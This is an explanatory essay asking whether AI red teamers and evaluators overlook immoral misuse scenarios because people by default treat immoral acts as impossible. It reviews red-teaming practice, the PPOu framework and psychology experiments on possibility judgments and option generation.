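# Do people overlook misuse of AI because it is morally unthinkable? Moral impossibility bias in red teaming and evaluation

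## How evaluators produce a list of threats

Moral impossibility bias is a hypothesised tendency to overlook immoral actions, as if nobody could do them. The idea comes from a finding in psychology that people who have to judge quickly often call immoral actions impossible. It matters for AI because someone usually has to think of a harmful use of a system before anyone tests for it. If the people listing harmful uses overlook some uses because those uses are immoral, the tests will unintentionally omit them.

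### Red teaming and AI evaluation

Red teaming means testing a system by looking for ways it can fail or be misused. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept the colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to test the security of classified systems. In AI, the red team typically works with the developer's cooperation and tries to get a model to produce something harmful. Majumdar and colleagues consider this narrower than military red teaming, which existed to attack the planners' assumptions, because AI red teams mostly look for flaws in an existing model.

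AI evaluation is a wider term than red teaming and covers any systematic attempt to measure what a system does and the effects of its use. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) discusses red teaming alongside benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and field tests, in which ordinary people use a system over several sessions while researchers watch. For the misuse risks that worry governments most, such as weapons and cyberattacks, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods: automated assessments, red teaming by experts, and human uplift trials, which measure what people and an AI system achieve together.

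Several kinds of people do red teaming. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) lists hired professionals and subject experts, contractors from outsourcing firms, crowdworkers whom platforms pay by the task, and unpaid volunteers. A company's own staff know the system best, but they may lack expertise in a particular threat or fall into groupthink. If they believe the company wants to ship, they also have a reason not to look for new dangers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Schwartz and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 pilot exercise whose online qualifier was open to any adult resident of the United States. Schwartz and colleagues value public testers because they may think of uses that experts do not anticipate.

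### From a thought to a test

A misuse scenario describes who could use a system to do what harm to whom. Threat generation means producing the list of misuse scenarios that an evaluation will test, and coverage is the share of the relevant scenarios that a person, team or method lists. Nobody can compute coverage exactly, because nobody has a complete list of the relevant scenarios. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, describe the possible malicious uses of a general-purpose system as "almost endless". They suggest finding candidates through experts in different fields, past incidents with related technology, existing taxonomies of risk, the worries of policymakers, and threat modelling, which searches a system for its weak points.

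Other lists start from legitimate uses. For *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) asked experts in US financial services to fill in a worksheet. They took six use cases from it, including credit memos and call-centre support, and expanded these into 107 test scenarios with a language model and several rounds of human review. The worksheet has a field for negative impacts, and with a method like this, a crime gets onto the list mainly if somebody thinks to enter it as a risk.

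Testers spend their time on the misuses they have listed, so a misuse that nobody lists usually goes untested. Goldstein and Sastry give the example of an AI system with a synthetic voice and radio access. If nobody asks whether it could break into air traffic channels and cause accidents, researchers may never red-team for the relevant capabilities or check whether pilots would be fooled. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or evaluate the prompt collections used in red teaming. They argue that these collections set the scope of an evaluation, so harms missing from them may stay unexamined.

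Automated red teaming still depends on someone's list of threats. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then had an AI attacker work from 45 versions of instructions that people had originally written for human testers. Changing the kind of harm in the instructions typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for changing the model under attack. They conclude that coverage is largely a design decision, and that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that testers were never told to look for. But their simulations measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of misuse a person thinks of.

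There are exceptions. Some exercises give testers an open brief, so they can stumble on a harm that was on no list. Evaluators can also add a scenario after a real incident.

Between a thought and a test, a scenario has to pass five steps:

1. It comes to the evaluator's mind. This is option generation, the step in which candidate actions appear before the person has evaluated any of them.
2. The evaluator judges that somebody could do it.
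3. The evaluator judges it likely enough, or serious enough, to be worth the effort.
4. The evaluator says it aloud or writes it down.
5. Somebody tests the system for it.

The order is a simplification, and the first two steps may be one event if people only think of actions that they already treat as possible. A scenario's chance of being tested is the product of its chances of passing each step, given that it passed the earlier ones. If each chance were 90 per cent, to take an invented figure, about 59 per cent of scenarios would pass all five steps. A modest bias at several steps can therefore exclude as many scenarios as a large bias at one.

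### A running example

Suppose a company has built a voice-cloning assistant, which can speak in the voice of a particular person. An evaluator listing its possible misuses writes "prank calls" and "fake advertisements in a celebrity's voice", but does not include impersonating a dead child to take money from the parents. In this invented example, the omitted misuse needs no more skill than the two on the list, because all three consist in making the assistant speak in a particular voice to a listener who will react to it.

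The PPOu framework shows what would have happened next if the evaluator had listed the threat. PPOu stands for plausibility, performance and observed use, the three stages Goldstein and Sastry propose for assessing whether people are likely to use a given system for a given malicious purpose.

A threat is plausible if the system can carry it out even once. Evaluators usually test this by red teaming. Testers would try to get the assistant to imitate a specific child and see whether its safeguards stopped them. They would not need a complete demonstration, because success at a similar task can be enough. How much evidence to require is a matter of judgment. A failed attempt does not prove that the system is incapable, since a better prompt or an added tool might have succeeded. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem.

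Performance is how well the system does it, including how reliably and cheaply, and above all how much better it works than the means an offender already has. Their cautionary example is an exercise in which students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The result caught the attention of policymakers and the press, but the exercise had not compared the chatbot with an ordinary search engine, so it could not show how much danger the chatbot added. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) similarly criticizes red teaming in general for ending exercises as soon as harmful content appears. For the voice assistant, a convincing recording would establish plausibility but would not show whether the recording would deceive a parent.

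At the observed use stage, evaluators examine whether people actually misuse AI in a given way, who they are, and how often they do it. The evidence comes from company monitoring, journalism and incident databases. It is patchy because offenders hide, and the cases that come to light may differ from the rest. Only this stage can correct a defective list. A reported case of someone impersonating a dead child would alert the next team of evaluators to the scenario, but only after a family had been robbed.

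Plausibility in this framework is a fact about the system, which testers check by trying. It differs from a default possibility judgment, which concerns the act and is what a person treats as possible at once, before reflecting. The evaluator leaves no record of this judgment. If the evaluator wrongly treats an act as impossible, they never apply the framework to it.

### The hypothesis

The claim under examination can now have an exact form:

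*When people list misuse scenarios for an AI system, they are less likely to list a scenario whose act they regard as morally forbidden than one whose act they regard as less wrong, where the two need the same skill and access and are equally familiar, likely, harmful and within the scope of the exercise; and this happens at least partly because their default possibility judgment treats the forbidden act as one that nobody could do.*

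The hypothesis is that evaluators leave some misuses of AI off their lists, and that they do so because those misuses are morally unthinkable to them. The first part could be true without the second. Whether instructions or structured methods correct the problem is a separate question.

The bias would be most effective at the first step, because the case of the dead child never comes to mind and the evaluator, unaware of the gap, has nothing to reconsider. At the second step, the evaluator thinks of the case but dismisses it with something like "nobody could do that", which confuses what people are able to do with what they are morally allowed to do.

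At the third step, the evaluator accepts that the act is possible but decides that nobody is cruel enough to do it. In this related error, the evaluator mistakes a prescriptive norm (what people ought to do) for a descriptive norm (what people usually do). Goldstein and Sastry mention another related error, mirroring, in which security analysts assume that adversaries will misuse a system in the same ways they would.

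Moral impossibility bias proper no longer plays a part by the fourth step. An evaluator who has thought of the scenario and finds it plausible may still not mention it, out of disgust or worry about what colleagues will think. At the fifth step, a tester who finds the scenario absurd may make two half-hearted attempts and record that the system cannot do it. The scenario then stays on the list with a falsely reassuring result. A failure at any of the first four steps leaves the scenario off the list, and the finished list doesn't show which step failed.

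Adding more people, the usual remedy, would also help less if they all shared a bias. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten evaluators think independently and each has a one-in-five chance of listing a scenario. The chance that at least one lists it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If a shared bias cuts each evaluator's chance to one in fifty, the figure falls to about 18 per cent.

### Other reasons for a missing scenario

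Most gaps in a list of threats probably have a more ordinary cause than moral impossibility bias. The evaluator may not know the technology, for instance. That doesn't explain the omission in the example, because an evaluator who listed fake advertisements already knows that the assistant can imitate a chosen person. It explains the air traffic case much better, because that misuse depends on an unusual combination of tools.

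An evaluator may miss threats because they don't care. In that case, they should list few threats of any kind, with no particular gap among the worst acts, and show little concern when someone points out an omission. Moral impossibility bias instead predicts that the people who find an act most unthinkable are the most likely to miss it, and that they will be appalled when someone points it out.

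A known threat may also be left off the list because somebody decided it was out of scope. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that the leading developers' safety frameworks concentrate on a subset of risks and give less emphasis to unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery. Developers have almost certainly thought of both. The decision to exclude a threat may be a bad one, but whoever made it can explain it when asked, and people who disagree can argue for different priorities.

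Asking the evaluator afterwards therefore separates some of these cases, but it can't distinguish moral impossibility bias from unfamiliarity. Someone who had never heard of such a fraud would also say "of course, I didn't think of it", and impersonating a dead child is surely a rarer idea than a prank call. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires a comparison with acts that are equally unfamiliar but less wrong, and the running example can illustrate the claim but isn't evidence for it.

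### Which links have evidence

Psychologists have tested how speed affects judgments about immoral acts, which is the starting point for this idea, but they haven't tested it on AI evaluators at work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that human red teams sometimes fail to identify vulnerabilities. The reasons practitioners give are mostly not moral. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), one red teamer said that colleagues who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for the bugs that the training suggests and become less creative.

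The steps in between are inferences: that default possibility judgments govern what comes to mind when a person lists threats, that this tendency persists in people whose job is to think like an attacker, and that any particular scenario is missing because it is immoral. No published experiment seems to test all three together, though the relevant work is scattered over several fields and one may exist.

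Evaluators do list monstrous acts, which counts against the hypothesis. Nearly every framework in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers chemical or biological weapons, and one names child sexual exploitation. A defender of the hypothesis can reasonably reply that evaluators inherit these categories, and that the bias should appear when people have to think up new and more intimate wrongs themselves. This reply narrows the claim considerably, and anyone who relies on it should say in advance which scenarios count as new.

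Second, evaluators have plenty of time to correct a snap judgment. The exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. If the bias works at the second step, half an hour of reflection may be enough to undo it. If it works at the first step, the threat hasn't occurred to the evaluator, so there is nothing to reflect on, and more time helps only if the evaluator comes up with new ideas.

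## Judging whether an immoral act is possible

The finding behind the hypothesis comes from *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017), which examined what people treat as possible before they stop to think. Earlier research had studied how people reason about possibility explicitly, with time to reflect. But people also assign blame and predict what others will do from moment to moment, and both seem to require some idea of what else could happen. Phillips and Cushman suspected that people rely on a default idea of what is possible without deliberating.

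### Fast and slow answers

The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave them short stories about someone with a problem. In the story that Phillips (2017) uses to explain the study, Josh is driving to the airport to catch a flight for a hunting safari when his car breaks down near a busy intersection. Participants decided whether it would be possible or impossible for Josh to do various things, which the researchers had written to fall into five kinds:

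- ordinary, such as hailing a taxi
- improbable, such as fixing the car by banging on it
- irrational, such as selling the car in exchange for a ride
- immoral, such as sneaking onto public transport
- physically impossible, such as teleporting to the airport

The stories contained 144 of these events in total. Half of the participants had to judge each one within 1,500 milliseconds, about long enough to read it and press a key. The other half judged the same events with no time limit.

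People called ordinary actions possible whether they answered quickly or took time to reflect. In TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, Phillips writes that participants in a hurry called immoral and irrational actions impossible almost 40 per cent of the time, while those who reflected rarely did. The effect was somewhat weaker for irrational actions.

The Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017), which draws on interviews with both researchers, gives different numbers. It reports that participants called as many as half of the immoral actions impossible under time pressure, and a quarter after reflection. It also says the slow group had to wait 1.5 seconds before answering, which Phillips's own summaries don't mention. The accounts agree that time pressure raised the rate a good deal, but they differ on the rate after reflection, since a quarter is hardly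 "rarely". The rate after reflection is more relevant to evaluators, because they don't work against a 1.5-second limit.

On either account, the bias is partial. Even hurried participants judged at least half of the immoral actions to be possible, so an evaluator who relied only on default judgments would still consider many immoral acts possible.

### One answer to several questions

Phillips and Cushman then asked other participants what the person in the story could, might, may or ought to do. With time to think, people treat these words differently. Josh obviously could sneak onto a bus, but most people would say that he ought not to. Under time pressure, the answers converged. Inside Science's *Humans Need Time to Realize They Can Do Bad Things* (2017) reports that participants accepted some actions and rejected others more or less regardless of the question, so they treated what a person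 shouldn't do as something the person couldn't do. On the researchers' interpretation, people first rule out both impossible actions, such as teleporting, and immoral ones, such as fare-dodging, and only later work out why they ruled out a particular action.

The last follow-up concerned force. People usually say that someone was forced to do something when they see no alternative, so these judgments should show which alternatives they consider. *It's not what you did, it's what you could have done* (Bernhard, LeBaron and Phillips, 2021) illustrates this with an older pair of cases, in which a chief surgeon orders a junior doctor to prescribe a drug and the doctor reluctantly obeys. Most people say that the doctor was forced to prescribe the drug if it will help the patient, but that he wasn't if it will harm the patient, even though the order and the surgeon's authority are the same. One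 explanation is that people count refusing as an option in the harmful case, because it is the decent thing to do, but leave it out in the helpful case, because it would be wrong.

Other psychologists explain such cases by a wish to blame. People who want to hold the doctor responsible for the harm have a motive to say that he acted freely. Bernhard and colleagues tested this with a situation in which nobody does anything wrong. A contestant on a survival show has to leave one of three items behind, and he leaves a ring. In one version the other items are an axe and a stuffed animal, and he could just as sensibly have left the stuffed animal. In the other version they are an axe and a fishing pole, and leaving either would be foolish. Participants were more inclined to say that he had to leave the ring in the second version. A wish to blame can't explain this difference, because there is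 nothing to blame him for. The paper is a draft that had not been peer reviewed.

Phillips and Cushman used judgments about whether someone was forced to act to test whether people's more complex judgments follow what they call possible immediately or what they call possible after reflection. Phillips reports that the answers overwhelmingly followed the immediate, default judgments. According to the paper's significance statement, which Bownds (2017) reproduces in *A moralistic bias in our default representation of what is possible*, reflection reduces the bias, but higher-level thinking still appears to depend on the default judgments.

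This result matters more for threat generation than the 40 per cent figure does, because listing misuse scenarios is also a complicated judgment that depends on a prior sense of what people could do. If people consult their defaults when they make such judgments, an evaluator could think for an hour about which frauds are most dangerous and still choose only among those that their default judgment treated as possible. But judging whether a character in a story was forced to act is very different from listing crimes, so the result may not carry over.

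Neither researcher considers the default a defect. Josh could do infinitely many things, and immoral actions are seldom good solutions to everyday problems, so ignoring them is an efficient shortcut. Cushman suggests that it also protects people from temptation, because admitting that something is possible might make it look attractive. In an Aeon essay republished by Big Think, Phillips adds that people who constantly considered whether others might rob or hurt them would find it hard to trust anyone, and he thinks this benefit of the shortcut probably outweighs its drawbacks. It probably doesn't for red-teamers, because the shortcut removes the actions they are supposed to find.

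### Repeating the experiment

Acierno, Mischel and Phillips (2022), in *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, repeated the possibility task with more material, using 12 stories with 20 actions each, four of each kind. In one story, Emily has baked a birthday cake for her son's class. Just before serving it, she realizes it contains nuts, which one of the children is allergic to. She could serve ice cream instead (ordinary), discover a nut-free cake in the house (improbable), postpone the party for a month (irrational), lie that the cake is nut-free (immoral) or zap the nuts out of it (impossible). The lie is a much more serious wrong than dodging a bus fare, and it takes no skill.

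In a preliminary study, called a norming study, 240 people rated how impossible, improbable, immoral or irrational the actions were, to check that the actions fit their intended categories. The ratings largely matched those categories, and participants rated the immoral actions as clearly more immoral than any other kind.

The researchers then recruited 192 people for the possibility task. Participants answered yes or no to whether each action was possible, either within 1,550 milliseconds or after being told to take their time and reflect carefully. Some people in the slow group answered quickly anyway, so the researchers classified each answer by its actual response time, counting 1,550 milliseconds or more as slow.

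The effect of speed depended on the kind of action (interaction χ²(4) = 45.82, p < .001). Hurried participants were more likely to say that immoral actions (t = 5.87) and irrational actions (t = 5.31) were not possible, but a little more likely to call physically impossible actions possible. This replicates the 2017 result with new participants and a larger set of actions. However, Phillips is an author of both papers and the method is nearly the same, so a flaw in the method would probably affect both.

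*The moral landscape of war* (Watkins and Brandt, 2019) provides a more independent check. The study was a registered report, which means that a journal reviewed the plan and agreed in principle to publish before the researchers knew the results. This makes it harder to bury a failure or to adjust the analysis until it gives a positive result. The study found the effect again, under the name "moral-possibility constraint". FORRT's online atlas of replication studies has an entry titled *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*. It lists this study as the only replication and marks it as successful, though whoever made the entry took the outcome from the abstract.

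Watkins and Brandt also found that the effect varied with how immoral the act was, for example between killing a person and torturing a child. (Setting the stories in a war did not change the effect as they had expected.) Presumably the effect is stronger for graver wrongs. If so, experiments with fare-dodgers may underestimate the effect for acts as cruel as impersonating a dead child. But torturing a child is also rarer than killing a person, so the comparison varies both immorality and rarity.

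### Children and magic

Young children appear to judge immoral acts the way hurried adults do, even when the children aren't hurried. Acierno and colleagues summarize two earlier studies (Shtulman and Phillips, 2018; Phillips and Bloom, 2017) in which children aged three to five said that immoral acts such as stealing were impossible and would require magic. They said this about as often as they did for acts that violate the laws of physics.

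Young children also made the reverse mistake. Shtulman and Phillips found that they tended to judge impossible and merely improbable events to be wrong, and even to deserve punishment. Acierno and colleagues found a trace of this in adults. When they asked 584 people whether the actions in their stories were permissible, hurried participants were more likely to say that improbable, irrational and impossible actions were not, although the researchers hadn't written any of these to be immoral. For example, it would be improbable for Emily to discover a nut-free cake in the house, but it would wrong nobody.

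Children and adults can give similar answers for different reasons. A four-year-old may not know how people steal things, but an adult who calls sneaking onto a bus impossible does know how people do it. So although the evidence fits the idea that adults never lose the childhood way of thinking and only learn to correct it when they have time, it doesn't establish it.

### Guessing, or saying no

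People make mistakes when rushed, so the time limit may only have made participants guess, or it may have made them say "no" more often, whatever the question. A reviewer raised the second possibility, and Acierno and colleagues answer both together.

Acierno and colleagues reply partly by pointing to average answers. If participants were guessing, the averages should all drift towards an even split between yes and no. If they were just saying "no" more often, they should judge every kind of action less possible. But the effect differed between kinds of action, and judgments of permissibility moved further from the midpoint under pressure.

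This answers the guessing objection less well than it seems to, because the example of movement away from the midpoint comes from judgments about permissibility, while the objection is most pressing for judgments about possibility. In the possibility judgments, immoral actions, which people mostly call possible on reflection, were judged less possible, and impossible actions were judged more possible. Guessing would also move both towards the middle.

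The ordinary actions in the 2017 study are better evidence against the guessing explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that "rarely" means reflective participants called 10 per cent of immoral actions impossible. Guessing alone could raise this to 40 per cent only if participants guessed on three-quarters of the trials. They would then also call hailing a taxi impossible more than a third of the time, and they didn't. The Gazette's figures make the guessing explanation even less plausible, because participants would have to guess on every trial to go from a quarter to a half.

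The other part of the reply, based on correlations, is stronger. Acierno and colleagues worded the permissibility question in five ways, ranging from whether an action was morally acceptable to whether the person should do it, and each participant answered only one version. For each version, they calculated the share of people who said yes to each action, then correlated these shares between versions. Across all the actions, the average correlation was 0.89 for slow answers and 0.97 for fast ones. Among the immoral actions alone, it was 0.23 for slow answers and 0.83 for fast ones. Fast answers about possibility also matched the answers about permissibility more closely than slow answers about possibility did. Random answers would have weakened these correlations, so guessing can't be the main explanation.

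A general tendency to say "no" doesn't explain the results either, because it would have made physically impossible actions seem less possible, and they seemed more possible. Acierno and colleagues add that a uniform shift towards "no" would change the averages but leave the correlations roughly unchanged.

However, hurried participants might still be giving a more selective "no", to anything that feels off. Lying about nuts may feel off whether the question is about possibility or permission. This would affect immoral actions more than ordinary ones, and it would raise the correlations between questions, because the same actions feel off every time. It is also quite close to the view of Phillips and Cushman, who think that people start by excluding such actions from consideration. It is still disputed whether a person who does this in any sense regards the act as one that nobody could do.

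This is hard to settle because "can't" is ambiguous. People say "you can't do that" to someone who is already doing it. Phillips discusses a driver who runs a red light, and argues that the speaker means something more than "you shouldn't", or they would have said "you shouldn't". But "can't" is also a common way of saying that something is against the rules. A participant with a second and a half to decide whether Josh could sneak onto a bus may take the question as being about the rules and answer it correctly. The experiment would then be evidence that people recognize wrongdoing quickly, but weak evidence about what they think can happen.

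There are two reasons to doubt that this explanation is complete. First, hurried participants also said it was impossible to do things like sell a car for a ride to the airport, which breaks no rule. Second, the children said that stealing would require magic, which doesn't mean that stealing is forbidden. Neither reason is decisive. The hurried participants may have taken "possible" to mean something like "a sensible option", which would explain their answers about both kinds of action, and children may differ from adults on this point.

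If an evaluator says "nobody could do that" and means that nobody is allowed to do it, the evaluator has no false belief about criminals. The evaluator would immediately say yes if a colleague asked whether a criminal could do it. Moral impossibility bias would damage an evaluation only if the evaluator left the act out when working out what might happen.

### Wrong or rare?

When participants call sneaking onto a bus impossible, they could be responding to its wrongness (a prescriptive norm) or to its rarity (a descriptive norm). Immoral actions are usually also rare, because few people do things that nearly everyone condemns.

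In the norming study, participants rated the immoral actions, such as lying about the nuts, as nearly as improbable as the actions that the researchers had written to be improbable, such as discovering a spare cake in the house. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations and not statistically significant (p = .07), whereas the improbable and ordinary actions differed by about 4.6 standard deviations.

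This supports the rarity objection, since it confirms that people see the immoral actions as rare. But it also makes the improbable actions in Phillips and Cushman's 2017 study a good comparison, because those actions were perfectly decent, such as convincing the airport to delay the flight. If rarity explained the effect of time pressure, time pressure should have affected the improbable actions about as much as the immoral ones. In his essay, Phillips says the effect appeared only for the immoral actions, and he concludes that probability alone can't explain it.

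Comparing fast and slow answers shows only how judgments change with reflection, and an action can show no change because people reject it at both speeds. For example, someone might think that Josh could not get the airport to delay his flight, and still think so after reflection. Acierno and colleagues describe earlier work as suggesting that people by default treat improbable actions as impossible, along with irrational and immoral ones. People might therefore dismiss both improbable and immoral actions at first, but reconsider the immoral ones more readily after a moment's thought. An evaluator who was unaware of this could easily blame morality for omissions caused by improbability.

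Bernhard and colleagues also found that both norms matter. In their experiments, people's judgments about whether someone had acted freely depended on both how good and how unusual the alternatives were. They think people consider alternatives that seem normal, and that an action can seem abnormal because it is wicked, foolish or just odd. On this view, moral impossibility bias would be one case of a broader tendency to overlook abnormal actions.

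The results for irrational actions suggest the same thing. Time pressure affected judgments of these actions nearly as much as judgments of immoral ones, even though postponing a party for a month, for example, isn't immoral. Participants also rated the irrational actions as more improbable than the actions written to be improbable, which makes it harder to tell whether people reject them because they are senseless or because they are unheard of.

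Comparing individual actions would be a more direct way to separate wrongness from rarity. Acierno and colleagues have published average ratings of immorality and improbability for all 240 actions, so a researcher could check whether, of two equally improbable actions, hurried participants more often call the more immoral one impossible. But the raters judged how improbable it was for Emily in particular to lie, and they may have thought it improbable because they assumed she was a decent person. If people infer rarity from wrongness, holding rarity constant removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

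Wrongness probably affects judgments of possibility in its own right, since the immoral and improbable actions were close to equally improbable but time pressure affected them differently. It seems much less likely that wrongness is the only factor, or that it is special. A test on evaluators should therefore use comparison scenarios that match the immoral ones in how strange and how pointless they seem, as well as in how often such things happen.

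### After the first second and a half

Every participant in these studies judged actions that a researcher had supplied. The results therefore apply mainly to evaluators who think of a misuse and dismiss it, and only indirectly to those who never think of it.

The studies are mostly reassuring about evaluators who have already thought of a particular misuse. Acierno and colleagues counted an answer as slow if it took 1.55 seconds, and that was enough to make people noticeably more willing to call immoral actions possible. If a couple of seconds removes much of the bias in members of the public paid three dollars for an online task, little of it seems likely to remain in a professional who has the scenario in front of them and time to consider it.

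If reflective participants really called a quarter of immoral actions impossible, as the Gazette reports, some evaluators might reject a workable scenario even after thinking about it. But the figure would also include people who misread the question, meant that the act was wrong, or had a practical obstacle in mind, such as a ticket barrier between Josh and the train.

Acierno and colleagues also found that slow moral judgments corresponded more closely to fast judgments about possibility than to slow ones. They take this as evidence that people rely on default possibility judgments when making moral ones. The result might suggest that the default still influences people after they have had time to think. However, the fast possibility judgments already seem to contain a good deal of moral disapproval, so they would resemble moral judgments whichever came first.

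People who have time to reflect don't always use it. Acierno and colleagues told the slow group to reflect carefully and take as long as they wanted. In the permissibility study, they excluded 51 people from this group because their answers took less than 1.2 seconds on average. Seven people in the possibility study answered just as quickly. These online workers had a reason to hurry, since they earned the same three dollars however long they thought. An evaluator has better reasons to be careful, but also has dozens of ideas to get through and may spend only a moment on one that seems absurd. The bias would matter at this step only if the evaluator rejected the scenario in that moment and never came back to it.

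## Which actions come to mind

People fail to think of many things they would accept at once if somebody mentioned them. Mills and Phillips asked people to name zoo animals for *Locating what comes to mind in empirically derived representational spaces* (2023). About 90 per cent thought of a lion and hardly anyone thought of a warthog, according to Nautilus' *Why Did That Come to Mind?* (2023). If asked, nearly everyone would presumably have agreed that a zoo could have a warthog.

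Listing misuse scenarios is more like naming zoo animals than like the speeded experiments, because evaluators have to think of the acts themselves. An evaluator could spend a week on the list without thinking that a criminal might use the voice-cloning assistant to impersonate a dead child, yet readily agree that it could happen once someone suggests it. If moral impossibility bias survives reflection, it most likely does so by keeping such acts from coming to mind.

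### Proposing options and comparing them

In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) give a detailed account of how options come to mind and test it in nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States. They point out that a person could eat thousands of different things for dinner. Comparing them all would take far too long, so the mind needs a quick way to pick a few candidates to compare.

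The researchers propose that people estimate the value of an action in two ways. Stored value, which they call cached value, is a rough average over past experience, such as "steak is good". People can look it up almost instantly, but it doesn't reflect the current circumstances. People work out context-specific value for the situation at hand, for example that steak is a bad idea tonight because the guest is vegetarian. This is more accurate but takes effort. On this account, people use stored value to come up with candidate actions and context-specific value to choose between them.

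In the formal version, a person in context C has many possible actions. The person calls K of them to mind, each with a probability proportional to its stored value V̂(A), and then chooses one of those K with a probability proportional to its value in that context, V(A, C). An action with a low stored value therefore usually does not come to mind, so the person does not consider whether it suits the situation.

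Morris and colleagues used a simulation to find out when this is worthwhile. They gave an agent 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Working out the context-specific value of an action took 1 unit, and carrying one out took 25. An agent that evaluates every action makes one perfect choice and then runs out of time. An agent that relies on stored value alone makes 41 choices, but they are less good. An agent that evaluates ten candidates each time can make 29 fairly good choices. Whenever stored value was an imperfect guide to the situation, the best number of candidates to evaluate was between 2 and 12.

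The simulation adds up earnings over many small choices, so missing a good option now and then lowers the total only slightly. Morris and colleagues exclude decisions people make only once, such as where to go to college. Writing a threat list is more like choosing a college than choosing dinner, because the evaluator does it once for each release and one omission may matter more than all the time saved.

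### Dinner after dental surgery

In the first experiment, participants imagined they had just had dental surgery. The doctor had told them to avoid food that had seeds, needed a lot of chewing or was moist, and they had 30 seconds to choose something to cook for dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind, including any they had rejected straight away. They rated each one on how much they liked it in general and how good it would be under the restrictions. The two ratings were almost unrelated (r = 0.07), which made it possible to separate their effects.

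Of the foods that came to mind among the 185 participants in the analysis, 66 per cent were above the midpoint of the scale for general liking and 13 per cent were below it. Only 49 per cent were above the midpoint for suitability, and 33 per cent were below it. People imagining a sore mouth kept thinking of foods they liked but couldn't eat. They still mostly chose suitable foods, with 85 per cent of their choices above the midpoint for suitability and about 3 per cent below it.

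Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment and also asked how often participants ate each food, because people often eat what they like and familiarity might have explained the result. How much participants liked a food in general predicted whether it came to mind considerably better than how often they ate it (standardized coefficients of 0.34 and 0.12). This gives the hypothesis some support, because rarity is the main rival explanation for why people overlook misuse scenarios.

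How much people like a food in general is always somewhat relevant to choosing dinner, however, so the researchers devised a task in which stored value was irrelevant. Participants first made 132 choices between pairs of months and learned that each month was worth between 1 and 12 points, which the researchers had assigned at random. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The researchers emphasized that the points had nothing to do with this second task.

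Months that had been worth more points still came to mind more often. The effect was small but appeared in three experiments, with 324, 373 and 326 people in the analyses. After a month came to mind, its earlier point value had no detectable influence on whether people chose it.

By analogy, an evaluator may know that their own distaste for an act has no bearing on what criminals do, and still think of fewer distasteful acts. But two other results complicate the analogy. The months worth the fewest points also came to mind somewhat more often than those just above them, apparently because extremes are memorable. And when all the months lost points instead of gaining them, the researchers found no significant effect of stored value. They suggest that only gains may affect what comes to mind. If so, stored value would promote attractive options without specifically suppressing terrible ones,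 and people would be as likely to overlook a merely useless act as an atrocity.

Participants reported afterwards what they had considered. This is a bigger weakness for immoral options than for dinner choices, because someone who thinks of a revolting option and drops it immediately may forget it or prefer not to mention it. A missing option therefore doesn't prove that it never came to mind.

None of the nine experiments was about morality. Applying them to misuse requires assuming that immoral acts have a low stored value. That is plausible for lying and stealing, which most people have done and regretted. It is less clear for impersonating a dead child, because an evaluator has no past experiences of it to average. Perhaps people extend the low value of similar acts to new ones, or learn it from how others react, but the experiments don't test either idea.

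### What is likely and what is good

The two-stage account fits a broader theory. In *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research across the cognitive sciences and concluded that the actions people consider by default are likely to occur and generally valuable. They propose that this bias towards useful actions appears in many kinds of thinking, including causal reasoning and moral judgment, and that it probably serves mainly to help people decide what to do.

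This broader claim is the one that matters for threat generation, because an evaluator is listing what other people could do with a voice-cloning assistant, not deciding what to do with it. If Phillips and colleagues are right, the evaluator will still tend to think of actions that would generally be worth doing. Flores-Kanter (2020), in a commentary also titled *How We Know What Not To Think*, argues that the theory should also give a role to emotion. Disgust or fear could then influence what comes to mind, though not necessarily by keeping bad acts out, because people often find it hard to stop thinking about frightening things.

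In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) measured how likelihood and goodness combine to influence what people think of first. They asked people for the first number that came to mind for everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person could watch in a day. Other participants estimated the average or ideal amount. In 26 of 40 cases, the typical first number lay between the average and the ideal, about twice as many as expected by chance. The average had a much stronger influence than the ideal (regression weights of 0.77 and 0.18).

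The researchers then invented a hobby called "flubbing" to control what people knew about it. Each of 400 participants saw how many minutes 100 people had flubbed in a week, with a health grade for each amount. The amounts were the same for everyone, but some participants learned that flubbing was healthy and others that more than a few minutes was dangerous. When asked for the first number of minutes that came to mind, the first group said 60 on average and the second said 34. Their estimates of the average amount differed much less, at 49 and 41.

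Bear and colleagues compared two ways the mind might combine an option's likelihood and goodness. If it adds them, a common but bad option will still come to mind fairly often. If it multiplies them, a very low score on either nearly rules the option out. Multiplication fitted the answers better. In the fitted model, an amount with the worst health grade had about a twentieth of the weight of an equally common amount with the best grade.

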